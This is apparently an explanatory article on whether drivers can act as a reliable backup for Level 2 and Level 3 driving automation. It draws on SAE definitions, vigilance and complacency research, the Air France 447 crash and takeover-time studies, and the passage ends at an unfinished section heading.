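# Responsible but not in control: drivers as the backup for automated cars

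## What is being asked of a driver who no longer drives?

Driving automation is hardware and software that does part or all of the driving for long stretches at a time. In most cars that have it, the car steers, brakes and accelerates, while a person in the driver's seat, the backup driver, has to take over when the automation fails or reaches its limits. Pilots and process-plant operators worked under the same arrangement long before motorists did, and the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described its central difficulty in 1983. In cars, it raises the practical question of whether people can do this job, and the moral and legal question of who is responsible when they fail.

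### Thirty-one minutes on a motorway

On an ordinary evening trip, a driver joins the motorway, settles at 110 km/h and presses a button on the steering wheel. A dashboard light turns green, and the car now stays in its lane and keeps its distance from the van in front. The maker permits hands-free use on this road, so she puts her hands in her lap.

For the first few minutes she watches closely as her car slows and speeds up with the van. By minute five her foot has moved away from the brake. At minute twelve the road bends through a junction, and the car takes the bend a little more smoothly than she would have. At minute twenty she looks at the centre screen to change the music and keeps looking at it until a camera behind the wheel detects where her eyes are and a chime sounds. The chime stops when she looks up. She has not needed to correct the car in half an hour.

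At minute thirty-one, the van swings into the next lane. Ninety metres ahead, a car is stopped in her lane with its hazard lights on. Her car stays at 110 km/h and gives no chime or message.

At that speed she covers about 30 metres a second, so she will reach the stopped car in just under three seconds. Braking hard on a dry road (at 8 metres per second squared, say), she needs 58 metres to stop. That leaves 32 metres, or roughly one second, to see the car, realise that the automation is not going to brake for it, and get a foot onto the pedal. Steering round it might give her a little more time if the next lane were free, but the van has just moved into it.

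### Control, the feeling of control, and responsibility

In an ordinary car, the person who steers also feels in control and is responsible for what happens. On this trip, the car steers, and the driver is still responsible but may not feel in control.

Whoever or whatever moves the wheel and the brakes has actual control, regardless of who sits in the driver's seat, and for thirty-one minutes that was the car. *Driverless Dreams* (Stayton, 2015) describes a car that lurched down Broadway in 1925 with nobody at the wheel, while a man in a second car behind it worked the controls by radio. When a similar car toured Milwaukee a year later, newspapers wrote as if it drove itself. The motorway driver, by contrast, sits in the driver's seat and would look like the driver to someone in the next lane, but she does not steer or brake.

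Psychologists call the feeling of causing and controlling an action and its effects a sense of agency. The driver's could be too strong or too weak. She switched on the automation, chose the speed and can cancel at any moment, so she may feel in charge of a car she isn't steering. Or after twenty quiet minutes she may feel like a passenger, even though she is still the backup.

Responsibility includes a duty to act, moral blame and legal liability. The duty exists before anything goes wrong, and she took it on when she pressed the button. Moral blame comes afterwards, from the other driver's family, from strangers and from herself. Legal liability comes later still, from a court or an insurer, under rules that vary by country. A driver can fail in the duty without deserving much blame, or deserve blame without owing anyone money. None of the three automatically decreases as the automation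 does more of the driving. Some Tesla owners use the company's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system for 95% of their trips, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips*, and they remain responsible for the car at all times.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually known as J3016, discourages using the word "control" on its own. Saying "the driver does not have control" can wrongly suggest that the driver has lost all authority over the car. At the levels of automation that rely on a backup driver, the system disengages as soon as the driver demands it.

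### Who watches, and who recovers

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, based mostly on who watches the road and who recovers from a failure.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Recovery from a failure | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and car share it | Driver | Driver | Set conditions |
| 2 | Car | Driver | Driver | Set conditions |
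| 3 | Car | Car | Backup driver | Set conditions |
| 4 | Car | Car | Car | Set conditions |
| 5 | Car | Car | Car | Wherever a typical driver could manage |

The car in the motorway trip has a Level 2 system, also called supervised automation. It steers and manages its speed, and the driver does the rest, which includes spotting whatever the car cannot recognise. *Driving Automation Definitions*, an online guide to the standard, puts it plainly: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". The maker decides where the system may run. For example, DeMattia reports in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* that Mercedes plans a hands-free version for approved American highways at up to 85 mph (137 km/h) from spring 2027, while its system for city streets still requires hands on the wheel. But SAE's definitions require only Level 3 and Level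 4 systems to enforce their own limits, so at Level 2 the driver must judge whether the system should be on.

At Level 3, conditional automation, the car does all the driving while certain conditions hold, and the driver may look away. These conditions can be very narrow. Mercedes' Drive Pilot worked only up to 64 km/h, in congested motorway traffic, in daylight and good weather, on roads with high-definition maps, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026). When the conditions are about to end, or the system detects a fault in itself, the car alerts the driver, who must resume driving. SAE International's chart for the general public (2021) summarises this as "When the feature requests, you must drive". If nobody responds, some Level 3 cars can perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre, an automatic stop or pull-over. The definition of Level 3 does not guarantee one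 in every case, so a human has to be available to take over.

A Level 4 car needs no backup driver. It too works only under set conditions, such as in a city centre or on a stretch of motorway, but within them it must bring itself to a safe stop whenever it cannot go on. If the person in the driver's seat is asleep when the motorway ends, the car may sound an alert because someone has to drive the last few miles, but it will stop safely if they don't wake. The levels are defined by the job left for the human, so a Level 4 car can be simpler than a Level 3 one. SAE's example is an airport shuttle on a closed track, which is far easier to engineer than a Level 3 car that drives in mixed traffic and bad weather.

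The difficulty therefore arises at Levels 2 and 3, but it differs between them. At Level 2, the driver no longer operates the car but must still monitor the driving. At Level 3, the driver doesn't have to monitor it either, but must still take back control when needed.

Engineers call the Level 2 job supervisory control. The supervisor decides when to switch the machine on and what to set it to, watches what it does, steps in when it goes wrong, and hands the work back afterwards. Stayton draws on research into this kind of work to argue that automated cars are much more of a human-machine hybrid than the word "driverless" suggests. The term does not fit Level 3, where the driver has no duty to supervise and is only on call. SAE calls the required state "receptive" and compares it to the way a person can become aware of a fire alarm ringing without having monitored it.

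All of this describes a job without showing that anybody does it, or could. In J3016, a "role" is what a person is expected to do under the system's design, so someone who falls asleep at the wheel while a Level 3 feature is driving is still formally the backup driver. An outsider also can't establish a system's level by testing it, because the level depends on what the manufacturer intended. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf point out in *Considering human/machine interactions* that whether an average driver can stay vigilant while the automation does most of the driving is a question for research on human performance. They also cite truck drivers who used Level 2 features as though they were Level 3, and whose attention lapsed. This mistake is easy to make because the level applies to whichever feature is switched on rather than to the car. One car can have several such features, so a driver's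 duties may change during a single trip while the seat, the wheel and the view stay the same.

### With a signal and without one

On the motorway trip, the automation gave no warning because it did not detect the problem. Suppose the driver makes the same trip at Level 3 and is reading. The system handles a stopped car in the lane, because avoiding obstacles is part of the driving it has taken over. But it cannot handle one of SAE's examples, a serious crash ahead where emergency crews are sending all traffic off at the next exit. It issues a takeover request and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the driver puts the book down, looks back at the road, works out where the crews want her to go and takes the wheel.

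A driver who gets a takeover request has not been following the road, but she knows to look for a problem and has to work out what it is. In a silent failure the car gives no warning, so she first has to notice that something is wrong, even though half an hour of good performance has given her reason to think nothing is.

"Silent failure" is not an SAE term, and the standard deals with such cases piecemeal. When a Level 2 system briefly misses something because of its inherent design limits, SAE does not count that as a system failure at all. Catching the miss is the driver's ordinary work. Two fatal motorway crashes in 2024 had this shape. In each, a Ford in hands-free Level 2 mode ran into stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, and investigators for NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) found no record of braking or steering beforehand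 by either the driver or the system. (The NTSB is the American agency that investigates transport accidents.)

Even when a fault does trigger a warning, the driver may have no time to prepare. In SAE's example, a lane-keeping camera fails, the warning appears just as the feature switches off, and the driver has to steer immediately.

At Level 3, the backup driver must also respond to some evident faults even if the system does not ask her to take over. She should feel the car pull to one side when a tyre bursts, for example, but need not notice that the glass has fallen out of a door mirror. This leaves a gap when the system misreads the road and does not detect its own mistake. The system is responsible for watching the road, the driver is allowed to look elsewhere, and nothing alerts her, so in practice there is no human backup for that failure.

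### Private drivers and paid ones

Companies that test automated cars on public roads often put a safety operator behind the wheel. The operator's only job is to catch the car's errors, and the employer can select and train operators, limit their hours and monitor their performance. A car designed for Level 4 is still a Level 4 design even when an operator supervises every mile of a test.

Even people paid to watch an automated car have trouble, and Bloomfield and colleagues give two reasons why they may become less effective as the car improves. First, when interventions are rare, operators find it harder to stay vigilant, more readily dismiss a sign of danger as a false alarm, and lose track of the situation they would have to step into. Second, engineers use the operators' interventions to find and repair faults, so the faults that people spot easily disappear first, and those that remain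 are increasingly the ones people are bad at spotting. That ought to apply just as well to a private car whose software improves through updates.

A private backup driver has the same duty with much less support. Nobody selected her for it or schedules her breaks, and she may well have bought the system to do less. Tesla's advertising includes an extreme case. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, found that the company's fine print requires the 93-year-old in one of its advertisements to watch the road, and noted that the drivers who most need such a system may be the least able to supervise it.

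### What a buyer can get in late 2026

The automation a buyer can get is mostly Level 2. In China, 70.5% of new passenger cars had Level 2 functions by July, according to Xinhua's *Chinese smart cars accelerate from test track to commercial competition* (2026). Level 3 there is still limited to pilot fleets on designated routes and road tests; TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026) reported the latest permit in early December. Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft* reports that in Germany, Mercedes and BMW have both dropped Level 3 for now, while robotaxis, whose riders are only passengers, are gaining ground.

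Tesla's system still needs a supervising driver, though the company has promised unsupervised driving in customers' cars for 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*). General Motors has set 2028 for a motorway system that lets the driver look away. Its product chief, Sterling Anderson, refuses to call it Level 3. According to Walford (2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*), Anderson sees a gap between systems that need a ready human and systems that do not, and says GM intends to skip it.

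## Why does reliable automation make people worse at rescuing it?

Bainbridge (1983) described the problem in *Ironies of Automation*, chiefly with process plants in mind. Operators' errors had contributed to the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant four years earlier, and managers, designers and regulators were calling for human operators to be removed from such systems. Bainbridge argued that automation still leaves operators with a job, one that people do badly, and that their role can become more crucial as the automation gets more advanced. Strauch (2017), in a tribute with the same title, counted 1,800 scholarly works citing the paper and judged that the problems were still unresolved.

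### Bainbridge's argument

She starts with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable. The designer automates as much as possible and leaves the operator the tasks nobody could work out how to automate, which may have little to do with one another. The operator also has to watch the automation and, if it goes wrong, call for help or take over.

Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with few adjustments, and the process settles quickly. An inexperienced operator overshoots, corrects, and overshoots the other way. This skill fades without practice, so someone who has spent years watching a machine may be a beginner again when it fails. They will also struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own corrections.

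Taking over from automation also requires knowledge. People need to know how the process generally behaves, which they learn through practice and forget when they stop. They also need to know what the process is doing at that moment, which takes time to work out. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, while the driver on the motorway had about one second.

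Automation also hands over control, or needs overruling, when something is already wrong, so the process is likely to need unusual actions. The operator should then be more skilled and less busy than average, but is probably neither.

Bainbridge cited Mackworth's 1950 vigilance research for the claim that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Researchers call this decline the vigilance decrement, and have since found it in semi-automated train driving and process control. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

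The last difficulty would remain even if people paid more attention. Managers install a computer in a plant because it makes decisions faster than a person and uses more information, but they then ask a person to check those decisions as it makes them. That person can at most judge whether the results look acceptable. This is less of a problem for a driver, who can see a stopped car without knowing how the software missed it.

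Bainbridge summed up the paradox by saying that automation gives the operator "a task which is only possible for someone who is in on-line control". The most successful systems, which rarely need rescuing, may therefore need the most spending on operator training. She also wrote that a process that can fail within seconds and without warning needs a reliable automatic response, whatever the cost. If nobody can provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the process should not be built. She was thinking of nuclear reactors, but her point also applies to the failure on the motorway, which would have been over in three seconds.

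The loss of manual skill may matter less in cars, because most drivers still do some driving by hand and braking hard is simpler than stabilising a reactor. The loss of attention and of an up-to-date picture of the situation should matter at least as much, because everything happens faster on the road.

### What people miss while they watch

Bainbridge was reasoning from a fairly small number of studies. Nearly a decade later, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues at the Catholic University of America measured automation complacency, the tendency to check a system less because it has usually worked. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), they gave 24 adults a simple flight simulation on a computer. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while software monitored four gauges and corrected any that drifted out of place. Each ten-minute block had 16 faults. The software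 missed some of them, and because these were silent failures that left its green "OK" light on, the participants had to catch them themselves.

For one group, the constant group, the software's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block for some people and 9 of the 16 for others. For the variable group, it switched between these two rates every ten minutes. Both groups caught about the same share of the software's misses at first, but from the second block onwards the variable group caught significantly more. After the fourth block, the variable group was catching over 80%, while the constant group's rate stayed low. The experimenters shut the software off for the last 20 minutes. The constant group then improved, but still caught fewer faults than the variable group.

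The researchers were somewhat surprised that, when the software's reliability stayed constant, the level of reliability made no significant difference. People whose software missed two faults per block did about as badly as people whose software missed seven. In this experiment, the constancy made people less vigilant, which doesn't fit the simple claim that better automation makes for worse supervisors.

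*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) used the same kind of simulation with 40 people over four half-hour sessions. When the software's reliability was constant, people became substantially worse at catching its misses after about 20 minutes. But they caught the misses very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task, and the software's reliability then made no difference.

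This result also limits what the half-hour rule can explain. If people could not keep watching, those with only one thing to watch should have done badly too. One likely reason they didn't is that the software was far from perfect, so there was usually something to find. The other is that complacency seems to require other tasks that compete for attention. People shift their attention from the automated task to the ones they must do themselves, and a driver who looks at the centre screen to change the music is doing much the same. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a later review, also gives attention the central role.

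Software that misses one fault in eight is far less reliable than anything a manufacturer would sell. Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, tested more realistic levels of reliability, again with people who monitored a display while flying a simulated aircraft. In one of the two studies, participants had only one failure to find in three sessions. Realistic reliability severely impaired their monitoring, and with highly reliable systems it kept getting worse as they gained experience. They also trusted the more reliable systems more, and monitoring got worse as trust rose. Reliability therefore appears to matter once failures become rare, even though it made no difference whether the automation caught 9 or 14 faults out of 16.

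### Losing the thread

Even a person who notices the problem may be out of the loop, meaning that they no longer follow what the system is doing closely enough to step in well. Someone in this state has lost what psychologists call situation awareness, which is knowing what is going on, what it means and what is likely to happen next.

Someone who controls a system by hand constantly gets information about it through the controls, and each correction tests whether the system responds as it should. Strauch describes an early experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people detected failures better when controlling a system themselves than when monitoring automation. But this advantage depends on how much else there is to do. Bainbridge cited work by Ephrath and Young in which hand control gave better results than an autopilot when there was one thing to control, but worse results in the complex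 environment of a cockpit simulator. Automation can give a pilot spare capacity, which helps if the pilot uses it to think about the flight.

In 1995 Endsley and Kiris compared several levels of automation within one task. They suggested that a medium level was best for keeping people aware of the situation and able to resume the work by hand. This idea is attractive to designers because it would keep much of the benefit of automation with less loss of awareness and of the ability to take over.

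A meta-analysis published in 2014 tested that idea on 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. More automation meant that the machine took over a later stage of the work (choosing an action, say, instead of only displaying information) or did more within one stage. The researchers ranked each experiment's conditions by degree of automation and by how well people did, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed, on a scale from −1 to +1. More automation went with better performance while the automation worked (+0.51), but with worse performance when it failed and people had to do the job by hand (−0.34). Situation awareness also tended to be lower with more automation (−0.29), though the individual studies disagreed. The researchers found no medium level of automation that gave the benefits without the drawbacks.

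The trade-off was much steeper where the automation went from analysing the situation to selecting the action. Among the six experiments that compared conditions on both sides of that boundary, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but only two of them seem to have measured that performance. If that boundary is real, a Level 2 car is well past it.

These correlations don't measure how many more failures people would miss, and they concern how much the machine does, not how often it fails. Most of the participants were students doing laboratory tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the 18 studies were reasonably selected but doubt that experiments like these can predict performance in any fairly complex system, where the parts interact in ways nobody foresees. Wickens, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, defends the trade-off as a guide for designers in *Automation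 Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017). The direction of the effect has decent support, but we can't estimate its size in a working cockpit or a car from these numbers.

Evidence from cars is less consistent. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings on Level 2 driving as mixed. For instance, some studies found that it left drivers with an unsuitable mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Separate experiments test how drivers perform when they have to take over.

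Manual skill probably fades more slowly than awareness does. In another of their 1992 experiments, Parasuraman's group had people do a task by hand for ten minutes, handed it to the computer for ten, and then gave it back, four times over. Performance did not drop significantly when people returned to manual control. But a ten-minute break can't show what years of supervising do to a person. Aviation offers a well-documented case of those long-term effects.

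### Air France 447

On the evening of 31 May 2009, an Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. It crashed into the Atlantic a few hours later, and the flight recorders lay on the seabed for almost two years. Once investigators had recovered them, BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) could give the sequence to the second. (BEA is France's air accident investigation agency.)

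At about 2:00 a.m. Universal Time, the captain went to rest and left two co-pilots in the cockpit. The autopilot was holding the aircraft at 35,000 feet in slight turbulence. At 2:10:05 it disconnected and sounded an alarm. Ice crystals had probably blocked the airspeed probes, and the computers could no longer reconcile the readings. The automatic thrust control also disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up.

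The co-pilot in the right-hand seat took over. The aircraft was rolling, and he corrected the roll with large movements while also pulling the nose up far too sharply for that altitude. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed. His colleague noticed the climb and told him several times to descend, but he never lowered the nose enough. From 2:10:51 the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither of them mentioned it. When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. It hit the sea at 2:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing everyone on board.

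The initial fault was modest, with the left-hand display showing a wrong speed for 29 seconds. When airspeed readings are unreliable, pilots are supposed to set a known nose angle and a known thrust, then work out which instruments to believe. Even in its altered mode, the aircraft would have roughly held its altitude if no one had used the controls to raise the nose, and moderate corrections would have dealt with the roll.

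Bainbridge's account of takeover fits this closely. The co-pilots regained control at night, in turbulence, in a control mode that made the aircraft handle unusually, and none of the messages on the screen showed that airspeed was the problem. BEA found that neither had any in-flight training in manual flying at high altitude or in using the airspeed procedure there. In the month before the accident, the pilot at the controls had logged 61 flying hours, with one landing and two take-offs.

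He had never had much chance to build the skill, so "skill fade" is not quite the right name for this. Bainbridge had anticipated this too, reporting a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. An internal Air France review quoted by BEA found that long-haul pilots, and pilots the airline had trained from scratch, sometimes had poor handling skills.

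Complacency explains much less here. The crew reacted at once when they were alerted that the autopilot was disconnecting. The BEA found no sign that they were drowsy, and they had been discussing the weather ahead. They had the equivalent of a takeover request and more than four minutes, but they never worked out what was happening, so a signal can regain a person's attention without restoring their understanding of the situation.

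Poor design made that harder. The stall warning depended on measurements that the computers rejected when the recorded speed fell below 60 knots, so it stopped when the plane was deep in the stall. When the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At times, guidance bars on his display also indicated that he should raise the nose.

Other crews had made some of the two pilots' mistakes. BEA compared the flight with 17 others in similar conditions and found that those crews rarely used the airspeed procedure either, and many thought the stall warning was false. In the known cases, however, the aircraft had not strayed far from its path. The airline, the manufacturer and the authorities therefore believed the procedure kept the risk under control, even though pilots mostly weren't using it.

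### Is better automation more dangerous?

People may get worse at rescuing automation as it improves, but they also have to rescue it less often. Whether the result is more danger or less depends on which changes faster. Let *f* be the number of failures per mile that need a human rescue, and *m* the share of them that the human misses or fails to recover from. The rate of unrecovered failures per mile, *H*, is then

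*H* = *f* × *m*

Here are three versions of a car, with made-up figures.

| Version | Failures needing rescue (*f*) | Share the driver misses (*m*) | Unrecovered failures (*H*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1 in 100 miles | 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 miles |
| Improved | 1 in 1,000 miles | 2% | 1 in 50,000 miles |
| Mature | 1 in 100,000 miles | 50% | 1 in 200,000 miles |

The early car fails so often that its driver never stops watching. The improved car fails a tenth as often, but its driver has relaxed and misses 20 times the share of failures. Unrecovered failures therefore double, which makes the better automation more dangerous. The mature car fails a hundredth as often as the improved one, while the share of failures its driver misses is only 25 times larger, so unrecovered failures drop to a quarter of the improved car's number.

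Improving the automation raises *H* only if *m* grows by a larger factor than *f* shrinks. Because nobody can miss more than 100% of failures, *m* can grow a thousandfold from 0.1% and fiftyfold from 2%, but it can only double from 50%. Complacency can therefore undo a great deal of progress while the driver is still attentive, but very little once she has stopped paying attention. Since *m* is never more than 1, *H* is never more than *f*. Even if the mature car's driver slept through every trip, the car would have one unrecovered failure in 100,000 miles, the same as the early car with its almost perfect supervisor.

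A failure is far more dangerous in the mature car, whose driver misses half of all failures, than in the early one, whose driver misses one in a thousand. But an average mile in the mature car is safer. These two claims are easy to confuse. Bainbridge's argument supports the first and is consistent with the second.

The 1992 experiment allows a rough check with real people. Participants using software of constant reliability missed about the same share of its failures whether there were seven per block or two. Since *m* barely changed, cutting the failures from seven to two cut the number missed by about the same factor, three and a half, so more reliable automation was better overall in that range. Bailey's results suggest that *m* does rise at more realistic levels of reliability, but they don't show whether it rises faster than *f* falls. Some cars may well have gone through a stretch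 like the one between the early and improved versions. Neither the laboratory work nor the formula can establish that any has, and the crash record is a better place to look.

The formula also treats all failures as equally bad and the number of miles as fixed. If engineers fix the easy faults first, as Bloomfield and colleagues expect, the remaining ones will be harder to recover from. A higher *m* reflects some of that difficulty, but the crashes may also be worse, and *H* only counts them. People may also use a better system for more miles. An owner who lets the mature car drive four times as many miles as the improved one will have just as many unrecovered failures in a year.

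As *f* falls, *m* also becomes harder to measure. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year in the mature car will need to rescue it about once in ten years, so she can't learn from experience how good she is at it. The maker can't learn this either without collecting failures from a great many cars and checking what the drivers did, not only whether they crashed. Aviation had earlier airspeed failures to learn from, but the people responsible for safety still didn't notice that crews weren't using the procedure.

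## How quickly and how well can a driver take control back?

In most experiments, drivers who get a takeover request brake or steer within two or three seconds on average, but they first touch the pedal or wheel well before they have the car under control. Drivers who get no request respond less reliably, and some never respond, even with the hazard in front of them.

### From the first glance to a steady car

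Suppose a driver is reading on her phone while the car drives itself at Level 3, and a chime signals that she must take over. She has to notice the sound and recognise what it means. She looks up, works out what the traffic is doing and decides whether to brake or steer. Meanwhile, she puts the phone down and moves her hands to the wheel and a foot to the pedal. After she brakes or steers, she needs some seconds more to steady the car in its lane and match its speed to the traffic. These stages overlap, so her hands may reach the wheel before she understands why she has to take over.

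Takeover time covers only part of taking back control. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) measure it from the request, or from a critical event on the road, to the moment the driver intervenes. In *The automation effect*, Pipkorn (2020) also looks at what happens next. She divides the response into a preparation phase and a phase of intervention and stabilisation, and a driver can fail in either.

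Researchers also disagree about when to stop timing a takeover, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), which reviewed 100 articles on the subject. Some stop at the first sign that the driver is physically ready, such as hands back on the wheel. Others wait for the first deliberate input, typically turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal past 10%. Liang and colleagues prefer the deliberate input, because getting physically ready seems to be largely reflex and takes almost the same time in different situations.

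Having her hands on the wheel doesn't restore a driver's feel for the car. *Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving* suggests that drivers look further ahead under automation partly to make up for losing the information about the car's path that they get from steering. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* reports that coordination between eyes and hands also breaks down, citing an earlier obstacle-avoidance experiment by Navarro and colleagues. Drivers in that experiment who took over from automatic steering strayed further sideways and came closer to a collision.

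### Two or three seconds, on average

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaging 2.72 seconds overall. One of the shortest was for people who had to brake when a bright red stop sign appeared, and the longest was for people given a 60-second countdown.

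Many of the studies had compared two conditions directly, which let the researchers estimate what each change adds or saves.

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the limit | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Visual task without a handheld device | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
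| Audible request instead of a visual one | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes and audible requests each come from five or fewer studies. The effect of a handheld device is better supported, since it also appeared when the researchers analysed all 520 averages together. Much of the delay seems to be physical, because moving the arms from a phone to the wheel can take longer than noticing and understanding the request.

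People take over more slowly when they have more time. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how fast drivers can respond from how fast they think they need to. A driver with half a minute may check the mirrors and adjust her seat first. In their statistical model, a driver looking at a fixed screen takes over in 2.15 seconds when the situation is urgent and 3.43 seconds when it isn't. The slower takeover could easily be the better one, because several experiments found that people under time pressure responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

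This may also be why age had no consistent effect. Older people generally react more slowly, but they may drive more cautiously and take over promptly even when they don't need to.

Practice makes the overall average look better than it should. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through more than one condition, so many of the recorded takeovers were not their first. A driver who has owned her car for a year without a takeover request is closer to a first-timer. The averages in some studies also exclude people who never responded.

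The average takeover time is a poor guide to the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulator to take over in non-urgent situations, sometimes while they were reading a newspaper. Their times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds at a simulated 70 mph, according to Eureka Magazine's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. They took longer, and their times varied more, when they were reading. In University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the researchers advise designers to plan for the whole range of times, not just the average.

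A driver can take 25 seconds to take over when the request is polite and she sees no danger, though she might have managed it in five if she'd had a reason to hurry. Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times varied much more in conditions where the average was longer, and they warn against using their averages to set a safe amount of notice. A driver who is asleep can take longer than anyone in the data.

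### Seconds into metres

At 74.7 mph (about 120 km/h), a car covers 33.4 metres every second. If it holds that speed, it travels these distances before the driver does anything.

| Time | What it represents | Distance at 74.7 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 s | Quickest takeover in Eriksson and Stanton | 63 m |
| 2.72 s | Average in Zhang and colleagues | 91 m |
| 7 s | Notice commonly given in experiments | 234 m |
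| 10 s | A longer notice period | 334 m |
| 25.7 s | Slowest takeover in Eriksson and Stanton | 858 m |

She then has to stop. If *v* is her speed, *t* her takeover time and *a* her braking in metres per second squared, the total distance she needs is

*d* = *v* × *t* + *v*² / 2*a*

The driver needs another 70 metres to stop if she brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared. With seven seconds' notice of a blocked lane, she has 234 metres in all, so she can wait up to 4.9 seconds before braking. If she brakes half as hard, she needs 139 metres to stop and has to start within 2.8 seconds, barely more than the average takeover time. Pressing the pedal hesitantly can therefore leave her with as much as two seconds less to start braking.

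Researchers call the notice a time budget. In the experiments that Liang and colleagues tabulated, the recommended budgets ranged from 5 to 15 seconds, depending on the speed, the traffic and what counted as a good takeover. On average, about six seconds, most of the budget, remained after the driver's first deliberate input. Seven seconds is the usual choice, but in one of the experiments that tested it, drivers still had a poor grasp of the situation.

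More notice helps only up to a point. A driver who gets a request long before there is anything to see may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. A car can also give ten seconds' notice of an obstacle only if it identifies the problem 334 metres away, and the stopped car on the motorway trip came into view 90 metres ahead. Pipkorn points out that a draft UN rule, which made the car wait at least ten seconds before starting a minimal-risk manoeuvre, assumed that cars could identify problems that early.

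### Takeovers on ordinary roads

The largest recent body of evidence comes from everyday driving. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 recordings of Level 2 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. They removed cases in which the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a light, leaving 6,206 takeovers that happened while the car was keeping its lane or following another car.

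When drivers took over by braking or steering, they began before the automation disengaged in 65.6% of cases, usually by less than a tenth of a second. The danger often kept growing after the handover. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the one ahead when the automation disengaged. Wang and Zhou calculated the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) and found that in 78.5% of these cases it fell lower in the five seconds after the handover than in the five seconds before. They estimate that half of the conflicts were over within about 2.1 seconds, but that roughly a quarter lasted more than five.

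A falling time to collision doesn't prove that the driver is failing. Let *s* be the gap and *c* the closing speed. If the car ahead keeps a steady speed, the driver avoids hitting it by braking harder than *c*²/(2*s*), but the time to collision starts to rise only when she brakes harder than *c*²/*s*, which is twice as much. If she is 40 metres behind and closing at 10 metres a second, the time to collision is four seconds. Braking at 2 metres per second squared will prevent the crash with 15 metres to spare, but the time to collision will keep falling for the first second or so.

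Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers. In 323 of them, the car was closing rapidly on another vehicle in its path. In 40% of those 323, the time to collision dropped below two seconds after the driver took over.

These drivers were in real traffic and hadn't been told to expect a test. But many had volunteered recordings from openpilot, a driving system that can also log what a car's factory automation does, and they may be more attentive than typical owners. Each recording also starts from an actual takeover, so the data can't show how often drivers should have taken over but didn't.

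Most of the rest of the research used simulators, which could make drivers seem slower or faster than they would be in a real car. Only 5 of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. People may respond more slowly in a simulator because they know a crash can't hurt them. Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of just 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, though the people in those cars may well have been trained operators.

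Experiments usually prepare people for the request. In the simulator experiment in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), the car drove at 100 km/h and issued a takeover request seven seconds before it would reach a collision ahead. The experimenters had told participants to stop what they were doing and start taking over immediately. The request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started, so the experiment measured how fast a briefed person can respond after a very short time away from driving. That is weak evidence about how someone would respond on her two-hundredth commute, especially since Zhang and colleagues found that people take over about half a second faster when they can anticipate a request.

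### Looking straight at it

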